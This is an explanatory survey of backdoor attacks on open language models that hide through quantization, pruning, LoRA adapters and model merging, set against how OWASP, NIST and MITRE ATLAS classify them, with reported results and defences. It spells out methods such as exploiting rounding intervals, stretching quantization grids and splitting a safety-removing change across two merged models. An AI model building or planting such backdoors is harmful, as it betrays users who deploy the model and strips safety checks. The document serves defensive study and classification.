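# How OWASP, NIST and MITRE ATLAS classify attacks through quantization, model merging and adapters

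## What are quantization, merging and adapters, and what do the three frameworks classify?

An open model is a language model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download, run and change those weights. Before a copy reaches its user, other people have often compressed it, combined it with other models or attached a small file of extra weights, and an attacker can hide malicious changes in any of these steps. Security teams classify attacks on AI systems using reference works, including the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (LLM stands for large language model), NIST AI 100-2 and MITRE ATLAS. Their publishers sort attacks by different principles, so the same malicious model can fall under different headings.

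### How an open model reaches its user

A developer first trains a model on a large body of text, then trains it further on smaller and more carefully chosen material (fine-tuning) so that it follows instructions. Someone else often does the later work. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2) that several organisations commonly divide data collection, training, deployment and application building among themselves, more so in generative AI than in older predictive systems.

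Suppose a developer releases a model with seven billion weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. At 16 bits per weight, the file is 14 gigabytes, too large for many laptops, so a volunteer makes a 4-bit copy and uploads it under a new name. Another volunteer averages the original with two fine-tuned variants and uploads the result. A company picks one of these copies, adds a file of extra weights trained on its own documents, and uses the combined model in a chatbot for its customers. The chatbot runs on weights that the original developer never released and may never have seen.

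The company has few ways to find out where its copy came from. According to OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, the descriptive pages that accompany published models don't guarantee their origin, and inspecting the model file offers little assurance. Vassilev and colleagues similarly write that organisations may be unable to audit weights as they often audit open-source code. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, would show whether a download matches the developer's own file. But a quantized or merged copy is supposed to differ from that file, so a mismatch doesn't help the company establish where the copy came from.

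### The arithmetic

Quantization means storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision. Vassilev and colleagues give the typical sizes as 8 or 4 bits in place of 32; developers of open models now commonly release weights at 16 bits, so in practice the step is often from 16 to 4. A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values. The simplest method picks a step size s for a block of neighbouring weights and replaces each weight w by the nearest multiple of s:

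q = round(w / s), ŵ = s × q

The file stores an integer q for every weight and one step size s for every block. With s = 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes the integer 2, and the model computes with 0.2 when it runs. Every other weight between 0.15 and 0.25 also becomes 0.2. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, unless the weight lies beyond the end of the grid. The seven-billion-weight model shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, plus a little for the step sizes.

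It follows that many different full-precision models round to one and the same quantized model, and that anybody who knows the method can compute the result in advance. A quantization-activated attack, in which the full-precision model looks harmless and the quantized copy misbehaves, exploits both facts. (Pruning, another way to shrink a model, sets some weights to zero or removes them.)

People often distribute quantized models as GGUF files, which contain the weights along with settings such as the chat template. The template arranges instructions and the user's message into the text the model reads. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) gives GGUF as an example of a format that lets an attacker change a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

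Model merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, usually without further training. The models need matching shapes, and they nearly always descend from the same base model. Subtract the base from a fine-tuned model, and what remains is the change that fine-tuning made. A merge adds a weighted sum of such changes back to the base:

merged = base + λ₁(model₁ − base) + λ₂(model₂ − base) + …

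For example, a weight might be 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 in the first fine-tuned model and 0.45 in the second. If both coefficients λ are 0.5, the merged value is 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.525, the average of the two fine-tuned values. Whenever the coefficients add up to 1, the base value cancels out and the merge is a weighted average of the fine-tuned models. Some merging methods also discard small changes or resolve sign conflicts before adding the changes.

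The merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the models merged into it. It can also perform well, and OWASP notes that merged models had reached the top of a public leaderboard. A contributor to a merge normally controls only one bracket in the sum, not the coefficients or the other models. A merge-activated attack, in which the contributed model looks harmless alone but the merged model misbehaves, has to work within that limit.

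An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour. SC Media, a security news outlet, gives summarizing legal documents and detecting fraud as typical uses. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W alone during training and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

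W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. The constant α sets the strength of the change; at α = 16 and r = 8, for instance, the formula doubles BA before adding it to W. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix W at rank 8, B and A each hold 4096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, or 65,536 together. W holds 16,777,216, so the adapter is 1/256 of its size, about 0.4%. A small adapter file can still make a large change, because the product BA has as many entries as W and can shift every weight.

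Serving software can keep the adapter separate and add its contribution while the model runs, so one base model can support many adapters. OWASP mentions vLLM, a program for running models, as a platform that lets people download an adapter and apply it to a model already in service. Alternatively, someone can compute W′ once and save it. The saved file is as large as the original and contains no recognisable adapter. People call this merging the adapter into the model, which is accurate because (α/r)BA plays the same part as a bracketed term in the merge formula.

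Quantization rounds a model's weights instead of adding to them. Rounding W and then adding the adapter generally gives different weights from adding the adapter first and rounding the sum, so testing one version does not cover the other.

### Three publishers, three units

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free security guidance. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks ten risks for people who build software on top of language models. The OECD's catalogue entry, *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, dates the first version to 2023. The list classifies risks, which are broad kinds of problem that OWASP describes with examples, preventive measures and attack scenarios. The 2025 edition, which OWASP (2024) announced in November 2024, ranks prompt injection first, supply chain third, data and model poisoning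 fourth and unbounded consumption tenth. The numbers show priority and do not divide attacks into separate kinds. OWASP acknowledges that some of the risks under supply chain also come up under poisoning.

This comparison uses the 2025 edition, but OWASP (2026) published a successor on 3 August 2026. The announcement credited hundreds of experts and research on thousands of real incidents. In it, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity described the new edition as the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data, so the 2025 order rests more heavily on practitioners' judgement. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, supply chain fell from third to fourth and poisoning from fourth to fifth because excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth to third.

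The US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a taxonomy and vocabulary for adversarial machine learning. This field studies attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. The March 2025 edition is by Vassilev and colleagues from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security. AI 100-2 organizes classes of attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

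The index at the front of the publication groups attack classes by the attacker's goal, which can be availability, integrity, privacy or (for generative AI only) misuse, and has a further heading for supply-chain attacks. Each class has a number, such as NISTAML.051. Some classes appear under more than one goal because an attacker can use the same technique for different ends. Attackers' capabilities distinguish attacks that would otherwise look alike. For example, an attacker with "model control" can alter a model's parameters, while one with "training data control" can only add or change training samples. In June 2025, on the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues, NIST reported an error on page x, where the index begins, and promised to deal with it in a future update.

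NIST AI 100-2 is voluntary guidance that creates no legal requirement or legal defence. Vassilev and colleagues present it as a common language for other standards to draw on. They say that attacks on the platforms that run AI systems belong in traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, and they do not attempt an exhaustive survey of adversarial machine learning. An attack may therefore be missing from AI 100-2 because its whole category was out of scope.

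MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, publishes ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE (2023) describes it as a knowledge base built on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system to test it. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its framework for how intruders behave in ordinary computer systems. ATLAS classifies techniques, each of which is one thing that an adversary does. It groups them under tactics, which are the adversary's purposes at each point, such as getting into a system (Initial Access) or keeping a foothold there (Persistence). Release 2026.07 of MITRE's data has 16 tactics. Many techniques divide into sub-techniques, and each has a maturity grade of Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. An analyst using ATLAS describes a real intrusion as a series of techniques, so an attack can have more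 than one correct place in the framework.

ATLAS also changes much faster than the other two. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the ATLAS team has moved to monthly releases. For example, the sub-technique that mentions GGUF dates only from 31 July 2026.

### Supply chain, poisoning and tampering

A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a component obtained from someone else. Poisoning corrupts a model through its training data or training process. Model tampering changes a finished model's weights or files directly. These categories can overlap because the first describes how the attack arrived, the second how the attacker made it, and the third what the attacker changed.

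A single model file can involve poisoning, tampering and a supply-chain attack. Suppose an attacker wants to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose (the trigger). The attacker trains a LoRA adapter on examples that pair a certain phrase with insecure code, which is poisoning. The attacker then adds the adapter to the weights of a popular finished model, which is tampering, and uploads the result under a name close to the original's. A company that downloads the model and builds on it suffers a supply-chain attack.

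Changing one detail of an attack can mean that a label no longer applies. An attacker who calculates changes to the weights directly, without training, has tampered with the model but has not poisoned it in the strict sense. An employee who slips bad examples into the training data of a model that the employer builds and runs itself has poisoned it, but this is not a supply-chain attack because no outside supplier is involved.

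The frameworks use these terms more loosely than they are defined here. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as interference during training, yet list model poisoning under supply-chain attacks in their index. MITRE counts direct manipulation of weights as a way to poison a model. OWASP discusses both poisoned datasets and direct tampering in its supply-chain entry. Two frameworks can therefore use the same word for different attacks, or classify the same attack under different terms while agreeing on how it works.

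### Four levels of coverage

Since headings alone are a poor guide, a comparison has to ask how much each framework's text contains about a given attack.

| Level | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Named | The attack has its own entry or is a listed example |
| Described | The text discusses the attack without giving it an entry or listing it as an example |
| Covered by general wording | The attack fits the text of a broader entry |
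| Absent | The attack fits nothing in the text |

Each attack gets the highest level that the text of one stated edition supports. Malicious LoRA adapters count as named in the 2025 Top 10 because OWASP includes them among its examples of supply-chain risk. In AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues discuss harmful quantized models made from harmless-looking originals but give them no item in the index, so that attack counts as described. A passage that covers only the operation, such as how quantization saves memory, would not count.

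"Covered by general wording" takes the most judgement to apply. The entry must fit the attack as written, without the reader adding anything to it. Even an entry that fits may be of little help, because a sentence about maliciously built models will fit almost any attack of this sort, and a defender would have to know about the attack already to recognise it there.

"Absent" is the strongest of the four verdicts and needs the most evidence. It requires searching the framework's full text for "quantization", "adapter" and "LoRA", and for related terms such as "compression", "conversion" and "fine-tuning". For ATLAS, the verdict also needs a release number, because the next month's release may add the missing material.

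## How can an attack stay hidden until a model is compressed?

An attacker can use the information lost in rounding to hide the difference between a harmless model and a harmful one. If quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, an attacker who needs a weight to be 0.4 in the quantized copy can set it to anything between 0.35 and 0.45 in the full-precision file. Moving one weight within that range makes almost no difference to a language model, but moving billions of weights, each within its own range, can change how the full-precision model behaves while leaving the quantized copy the same.

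In a quantization-activated attack, which NIST AI 100-2 covers in one paragraph, the attacker starts with a model that is harmful when quantized. They adjust its full-precision weights until it behaves well in tests, but keep each weight within the range that rounds to the same quantized value. Quantizing the adjusted model therefore produces the same harmful copy. The victim triggers the attack by quantizing the model to fit it onto a smaller machine, so nobody has to type a secret phrase.

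Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, put the idea geometrically. If weight i can lie anywhere between Lᵢ and Uᵢ without changing its rounded value, then all the full-precision models that share one quantized copy fill a box with as many dimensions as the model has weights:

E = [L₁, U₁] × [L₂, U₂] × … × [L_d, U_d]

The proof shows that two models can behave differently even when they are in the same box, meaning that their weights round to the same quantized values. On an evenly spaced grid, the quantized model is at the centre of the box, so a company that tests the full-precision model and deploys the quantized one is deploying a different model from the one it tested. The proof doesn't show that the box is large enough to hide anything useful to an attacker, but experiments have mostly found that it is.

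### From image classifiers to GGUF files

Researchers first tried the attack on image classifiers. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes an attacker who retrains a model so that quantizing it makes it useless or activates a backdoor. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to language models with one to seven billion weights, using three common quantization methods: 8-bit LLM.int8() and the 4-bit formats NF4 and FP4. All three apply a fixed rounding rule, so an attacker can compute the exact interval within which each weight can change without changing its quantized value. An attacker who keeps each weight in the overlap of its three intervals can publish one file that works against all three methods.

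The clearest result came from a code-writing task. The original StarCoder-3b model produced secure code in 70.5% of test cases. The attacked version scored 82.6% at full precision, so a user comparing the two would have preferred it. After quantization it scored 2.8% with LLM.int8(), 5.6% with NF4 and 7.2% with FP4. These scores are a narrow measure of security, since the tests covered only four kinds of vulnerability in Python.

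Egashira and colleagues also made models insert advertising after quantization. An attacked Gemma-2b mentioned McDonald's in 0.13% of its answers at full precision and in 74.7% under FP4. They had less success making quantized models refuse harmless requests, with a refusal rate of at most 39.1%. Ordinary safety training didn't protect against the advertising attack. In Phi-3-mini, which had undergone such training, the share of answers mentioning McDonald's rose from 0.27% at full precision to 72.3% under LLM.int8().

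These methods are simple enough for users to run themselves, but many people instead download a GGUF file that somebody else has quantized, often with a family of methods called k-quants. A k-quant searches for the step size and offset that best fit a block of weights. Each weight's interval therefore depends on the other weights in its block, and the attacker can't compute it exactly.

In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed that approximate intervals are good enough for the attack. They estimated the intervals from the rounding error, the distance between each weight and its quantized value. About 80% of the weights kept their quantized values as long as the scales of their blocks did not change. A single attacked copy of Llama-3.1-8B misbehaved under all nine k-quant types they tried, from 2 to 6 bits. It wrote secure code 100% of the time at full precision and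 11.3% to 44.4% of the time after quantization. The largest gaps between full precision and a quantized copy were 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for the inserted brand name and 30.1 for unwarranted refusals.

They also trained models to drop their safety behaviour. Qwen2.5-3B complied with 6.0% of harmful requests before the attack. The attacked version complied with 8.0% at full precision and 93.7% in a 4-bit GGUF copy. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 10.3% before the attack. Its attacked version complied with none at full precision and 75.0% when quantized.

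In this scenario, the attacker may upload only the full-precision model. An honest volunteer then quantizes it and unknowingly publishes a harmful GGUF file. Checking the volunteer's reputation would not protect a company that downloads the file. A GGUF file can also carry a malicious chat template.

### Pruning as the trigger

Pruning also discards information, and an attacker can exploit it in a similar way. Suppose one large weight contributes +3 to a harmful signal and thirty small weights contribute −0.1 each. The contributions cancel, so the model looks harmless. A pruning method that removes the smallest weights deletes those thirty and leaves the +3 contribution.

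In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built such models and pruned them with the three algorithms available in vLLM. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also factors in how active each weight's input is, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes. The three algorithms largely pick out the same weights as least important, so the attacker can predict well which ones the victim will prune. In most of the settings tested, pruning removed more than 99% of the weights that hid the behaviour.

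Across five models, the attacks' highest success rates after pruning were 95.7% for making a model comply with harmful requests, 98.7% for making it refuse harmless ones and 99.5% for making it insert a brand name. Results varied with the pruning method and the share of weights removed. An attacked Llama-3.1-8B inserted the brand name in 98.8% of answers after Wanda removed half its weights, but in only 9.1% after SparseGPT removed a fifth. Quantizing the pruned models had little further effect, leaving success rates at 85% to 128% of their earlier values.

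### The attacks of 2026

*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) keeps the setting of the 2024 attack but strengthens the training. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) compared the two attacks on Gemma-2-2B. Averaged over LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, the older attack inserted its brand name in 37.78% of answers and the newer one in 99.33%. But the newer attack isn't always stealthy. In one configuration, the full-precision model already complied with 66.67% of harmful requests, so a test before quantization would have exposed the attack.

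Seo and colleagues also tested an attack that Zhan and colleagues published in 2026, which changes the quantization grid. Many quantizers derive the step size from the largest weight in a block. If the step is one seventh of that weight, a block whose largest weight is 0.7 has a step of 0.1. If the attacker puts a weight of 7 in the block, the step grows to 1 and every weight between -0.5 and 0.5 rounds to zero, much as in pruning. In the eight configurations where the attack worked, its success rate averaged zero before quantization and 68.17% after.

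The consequences can be more serious when a model acts as an agent, because software may execute its output before anyone reads it. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) found that the 2024 approach ruined an agent's ability to call tools. The quantized model issued about five calls where one was expected, and an ordinary check would have rejected them. Their own version changed only part of the network and preserved most of that ability. Across six models and three tasks, none of the full-precision models misbehaved. After quantization, the attack succeeded in 76% to 100% of cases under the most effective of the three formats. In a simulated banking task, the quantized agent copied private account details into an outgoing payment in all 20 trials for each detail.

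Liu and Yan's attack needs both quantization and a specific phrase in the input. This makes it harder to find, because a tester who quantizes the model but never enters the phrase will usually see normal behaviour.

An attacker may not even need to touch the base model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, put the whole attack into a LoRA adapter. The victim tests the adapter on a trusted base model W, then quantizes the base to save memory:

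tested: W + ΔW  deployed: Q(W) + ΔW

Here ΔW is the adapter's contribution and Q(W) is the quantized base. The adapter is the same in both sums, so any change in behaviour must come from the rounding error, Q(W) − W. That error is predictable because the base and common quantizers are public. Li and colleagues trained adapters to respond to it.

One of their adapters, a content moderator for Llama-3.1-8B, wrongly answered "safe" to a restricted category of request in 7.33% of cases on the full-precision base model and 70.67% when the base was quantized to NF4. A harmless adapter for the same job went from 7.33% to 7.67%, so quantization alone does not explain the jump. Across three tasks and five 4-bit quantization methods, the attack's success rate ranged from 47.67% to 100%. The attack had side effects in some settings. Under plain rounding, for example, the adapter for choosing software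 functions also made the attacker's choice on 14% of requests outside the target category.

### Does the attacker need to know the victim's quantizer?

The attacker needs to know how the likely compression methods work, which is easy because the code is public. Predicting which method the victim will use is harder. Dardini and colleagues distinguish an outsider, who can only target common defaults, from an insider such as a vendor, who knows the method in advance.

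Researchers used two translation models to test how well an attack works when the attacker wrongly guesses the victim's quantization format. The attack made the models swap "friendly" and "hostile" when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. In NLLB-200, an attack tuned for 8 bits succeeded on 83.99% of the relevant terms when the victim also used 8 bits. It succeeded on 46.33% under NF4 and only 5.12% under two other 4-bit formats. In M2M100, success fell from 86.44% to 5.46% under NF4. Changing the quantizer can therefore defeat an attack, but a defender can't count on it, and the number of bits doesn't reliably predict which change will work. These figures come from synthetic messages, which may have made the swap easier to learn.

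Attackers can prepare for several quantization methods at once, as Egashira and colleagues did in 2024 using the overlapping intervals. In tests by Li and colleagues, adapters trained only for NF4 succeeded in at least 91.67% of cases under NF4, but in no more than 42.67% under the other four methods. Adapters trained for all five succeeded in more than 47% of cases under every method.

Attacks have had mixed results against GPTQ, a popular method that adjusts later weights to compensate for earlier rounding errors. Liu and Yan's attack carried over to AWQ, which rounds each weight separately, with 87% success, but it failed completely on GPTQ. In *Mind the Gap*, an attack aimed at GPTQ lowered the share of secure code from 96.0% to 42.6%, but the brand name appeared in only 1.1% of answers. Li and colleagues' adapters succeeded on five methods, including GPTQ. GPTQ hinders attacks that rely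 on exact intervals, but an attacker who plans for it can still succeed.

An attacker who targets pruning can know even less about how the victim will compress the model. The attack in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* worked without the attacker knowing which pruning algorithm the victim would use or how many weights the victim would remove.

### Noise and other defences

Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing pushes some of them across a rounding boundary, so the victim no longer gets exactly the quantized model that the attacker prepared. In the 2024 experiments on Phi-2, the results depended heavily on the amount of noise. The table shows the results after 8-bit quantization, with the model's score on a standard programming test used to measure its remaining ability.

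| Noise (standard deviation) | Secure code | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

The right amount also varies by model. In the GGUF experiments, 0.001 suited Qwen2.5-3B but noticeably reduced the ability of Llama-3.1-8B, for which 0.0001 was enough. Egashira and colleagues found these levels by trying several and measuring how much of the attack remained. A defender who doesn't know whether a model has been attacked, or what the attack does, can't measure this.

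Noise also fails against the attack that stretches the grid. Seo and colleagues found that noise of 0.001 lowered the attack's success rate only from 68.17% to 58.67%. QuantGuard, a defence that chooses afresh whether to round weights up or down, didn't lower it at all, leaving it at 69.42%. QuantGuard had worked well against the older attacks, but it only chooses between points on the grid, so it can't repair a grid that the attacker has distorted.

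*ReQOR*, the defence that Seo and colleagues propose, runs harmless text through the quantized model and compares each component's output with what the full-precision component would produce from the same input. It then adds a correction along the directions in which the two differ most. The full correction cut the grid-stretching attack to 0.33%, but it raised average memory use in their main tests from 2.81 to 4.90 gibibytes, losing a good part of the memory saved by quantization. A smaller correction cut the attack to 6.92% and needed 2.90 gibibytes. Both require the full-precision file, and nobody has yet tested them against an attacker who designs around them.

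Another defence, QVec, subtracts the shift in the weights that quantization causes. According to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), it significantly improved code security under every quantization method tested. Seo and colleagues confirm that it suppresses the older attacks, but it also lowers scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by roughly 5 to 11 percentage points. The grid-stretching attack still succeeded 65.58% of the time against QVec.

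Testing the quantized copy is simpler than any of these repairs. Li and colleagues propose giving the same labelled questions to the model before and after quantization, and rejecting it if too many correct answers become wrong in any category. The defender repeats the test whenever the quantization settings change. This should catch an attack that inserts a brand name into most answers or stops a moderation filter from working. It can miss Liu and Yan's attack unless the tester also searches for trigger phrases. Inspecting the weights is no substitute, because the statistics Liu and Yan checked matched those of the clean model to three or four significant figures. Someone who has only a GGUF file can test its behaviour but has no original to compare it with.

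Defences against the pruning attack are less developed. In a Llama model pruned with Wanda, restoring the weights that had hidden the harmful behaviour cut compliance with harmful requests from 92.3% to 1.3%, but this requires knowing which weights the attacker used. When Egashira and colleagues had to guess them from the attacked model, compliance was still 35.7%. In another test, a few steps of further training on examples of refusals brought compliance close to zero, but this works only if the defender already suspects what the attack does.

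### Poisoned calibration data

Some compression methods, including GPTQ, AWQ and SparseGPT, run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find out which weights matter. An attacker who controlled this data could in principle influence how the compressed model behaves without altering the original model. The evidence that this would work on language models is indirect.

In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira and colleagues tested a defence that replaced ordinary calibration text with harmful requests paired with refusals. Compliance with harmful requests after SparseGPT pruning fell from 89.3% to 1.0% in OLMo-2-7B and from 86.7% to 3.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. With Wanda pruning, the change had little effect, and OLMo's compliance rose from 80.7% to 86.7%. Calibration data can strongly influence safety when the algorithm uses it to adjust the surviving weights, as SparseGPT does.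 Harmful calibration examples could plausibly make a model less safe, but the experiment did not test them.

*Q-resafe* (2025) comes closer to testing the attack. It includes tests of models quantized with harmful instructions and matching harmful answers. But that procedure also fine-tunes the model, so it combines calibration with ordinary poisoning and can't show what harmful calibration text would do alone.

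### Safety loss without an attacker

Compression can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) treats quantization as one of several generic disturbances, along with random noise and hardware faults, that may be enough to do this. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites work in which quantized models returned to unsafe behaviour while still predicting text well, so the usual quality checks can miss the damage. It also cites work in which quantization restored up to 83% of the sensitive information that models had been trained to forget.

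To tell whether harmful behaviour comes from an attack or from compression itself, an experimenter has to compress an unattacked model in the same way. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* makes this comparison for pruning. The table below shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with. In the "2:4" column, pruning removes two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some hardware can run faster.

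| Model | Unpruned | Wanda, 20% removed | Wanda, 50% removed | Wanda, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 7.7 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, attacked | 9.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 7.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attacked | 2.0 | 93.3 | 92.3 | 63.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, original | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 21.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, attacked | 3.0 | 91.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 |

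Light pruning barely affected the original models' safety, but the 2:4 pattern made all three much less safe. The attacked models were far worse in every pruned column, but the gap isn't always so wide. When SparseGPT applied the 2:4 pattern to Llama-3.1-8B, the attacked model complied with 19.3% of harmful requests and the original with 18.7%, rates too close to tell the two apart.

The kind of bad behaviour a compressed model shows is sometimes a better clue to an attack than the amount. Accidental damage from compression tends to weaken something the model had learned, such as refusing dangerous requests, and doesn't make it start recommending a restaurant chain. In the same experiments, the original models mentioned McDonald's in at most 0.1% of answers, however they were pruned. An attack that only removes refusals is therefore much easier to mistake for accidental damage.

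Quantization can also improve safety when done for that purpose. *Q-realign* (2026) reports using quantization to restore safety behaviour that fine-tuning had damaged in a seven-billion-weight model, in under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

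## How can an attack arrive through a merge or an adapter?

A quantization-activated attack works because the attacker can compute what the victim's quantizer will do. An attacker who contributes a model to a merge knows much less, because the victim usually decides the rest of the merge after the attacker has uploaded it. An adapter gives the attacker more control than a merge does, because users often apply it at full strength to a public base model that the attacker has already studied.

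### How merging dilutes a backdoor

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a base model until it contains a backdoor, and a user then merges it with other models. The merge scales down the attacker's whole change to the base, including the backdoor. In Task Arithmetic, the basic merge formula, a common scaling coefficient is 0.3. If the trigger raised the score of the attacker's chosen answer by 2 points before the merge, it now raises it by roughly 0.6, which is too little if that answer needed a full extra point to win.

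Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, measured this dilution in CLIP, a family of image models that classify pictures by matching them to written class names. They merged six specialised models, one of which had a backdoor. BadNets, a standard attack triggered by a small patch in the image, succeeded on 100% of triggered images before the merge and 4.99% afterwards. None of the four older attacks they tried exceeded 28.29% after merging. Dilution is reliable enough that Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, list merging with clean models among the known defences against backdoors.

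### Backdoors that survive a merge

The attacker doesn't know the merging coefficient, so Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that works across its whole range. At a coefficient of 0, the attacker's model contributes nothing, so the attacker searches for a trigger patch that already pushes the unmodified base model towards the chosen class. At a coefficient of 1, ordinary backdoor training is enough. For values in between, the attacker trains on blends of the two models' internal representations of each triggered image.

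After merging, the optimised patch alone succeeded on 11.47% to 52.27% of images, and the blended training alone on at most 21.76%. Together they succeeded on 96.71% to 99.98% across five merge methods. Under Task Arithmetic, the success rate fell only from 100% to 92.52% as the number of merged models rose from two to eight. With six models, accuracy on ordinary images was 76.39%, against 76.51% for a clean merge, so a user checking accuracy would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

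The attacker can even target a skill that somebody else contributed. In one test, the attacker supplied a model for recognising everyday objects, and another contributor supplied one for traffic signs. When pictures of other signs contained the attacker's trigger, the merged model classified them as stop signs in 92.88% to 99.06% of cases. The attacker needed only the name of the target class and five pictures of it.

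When Yuan and colleagues tried this design on a language model, Llama-3-8B, it succeeded in 0% of cases both before and after merging, which they attribute to a training method that suits image encoders. *LoBAM* (2024) instead amplifies the part of the attacker's change that carries the backdoor. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, an amplification factor of 2 led to 0.4% success after merging. A factor of 3.5 raised success to 100% but cut the merged model's accuracy at detecting hate speech to 60.8%, from 85.8% for a clean merge, which a user would probably notice.

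Merge Hijacking isolates the backdoor before amplifying it. The attacker trains two copies of the base model on the same data, but adds poisoned examples for one of them. Subtracting the clean copy's weights from the poisoned copy's leaves mostly the backdoor. The attacker randomly drops some entries of this difference, keeping large ones more often, then doubles the rest and adds them to the base model. The attacker then trains the model further to give it a useful skill to advertise. Averaging three models scales each one's changes by one third, so doubling leaves the backdoor at about two thirds of its original strength instead of one third.

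Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B with four merge methods, and it succeeded in more than 90% of cases. On Llama-3-8B under Task Arithmetic, the success rate was 100% whether they merged two models or six. The backdoor also survived merging with other people's published models, including a mathematics model from NVIDIA. The success rate was still high when the malicious model's coefficient was 0.2, but it dropped at lower values. However, a rare word in the input usually just made the model print a fixed word instead of an answer, and this simple behaviour is easier to preserve than a habit of writing insecure code.

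Defences applied after the merge had mixed results. Rewording every input with a second language model lowered the attack's success rate to about 40%. Fine-tuning on clean examples and then pruning had no effect. A third defence, CleanGen, compares the model's output with that of a reference model and replaces suspicious words. It completely stopped the attack that made the model output a fixed word, but accuracy at detecting hate speech fell from 84.8% to 56.8%. When the attacker made the model give the wrong label instead, the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time against CleanGen.

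*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) reports a method that uses merging to strengthen a backdoor, and a defence that subtracts a backdoor-like change from the merged weights. It reports that the defence works even when the user knows nothing about the attack.

### Attacks that a merge activates

A backdoor built to survive merging is already in the file the attacker uploads, so a tester who happened on the trigger could find it there. In a merge-activated attack, even the correct trigger does nothing until the model is merged. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of this attack, called MergeBackdoor.

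The MergeBackdoor attacker trains two or more models together. In every round, the attacker temporarily merges them, training the merged model to respond to a trigger and the separate models not to. Wang and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, on the text model BERT and on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using 12 datasets and four merge methods. The merged model responded to the trigger nearly 100% of the time, while the separate models responded no more often than chance. Detection tools did not reliably find anything wrong with the models before the merge. But the victim has to choose at least two of the attacker's models, which is unlikely on a site that hosts many thousands of models.

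*TrojanMerge*, the method that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, propose, also needs two malicious models but no trigger. The attacker first estimates ΔW, the part of a layer's weights that matters most for refusing harmful requests. The attacker then splits twice that amount into two pieces, ΔU₁ + ΔU₂ = 2ΔW, and subtracts one piece from each model's matrix U. Averaging the two models gives

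½(U₁ − ΔU₁) + ½(U₂ − ΔU₂) = ½(U₁ + U₂) − ΔW

Averaging the models removes exactly the part that the attacker wanted to remove. Many pairs of pieces add up to 2ΔW, so the attacker can look for a pair that does little damage to either model alone. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, original | 3.1 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
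| First model, altered | 26.3 | 23.3 | 23.1 |
| Second model, original | 8.1 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
| Second model, altered | 29.0 | 3.1 | 26.2 |
| Originals merged | 1.9 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Altered models merged | 71.9 | 81.0 | 85.4 |

Li and colleagues describe the altered models as about as safe as the originals, which is fair for Mistral and the second Llama 3 model. The other three altered models answered roughly 20 percentage points more of the harmful requests than their originals did, a difference that a tester would see by comparing them. The alterations also reduced general knowledge. The first Mistral model's score on the MMLU test fell from 64.1% to 48.1%.

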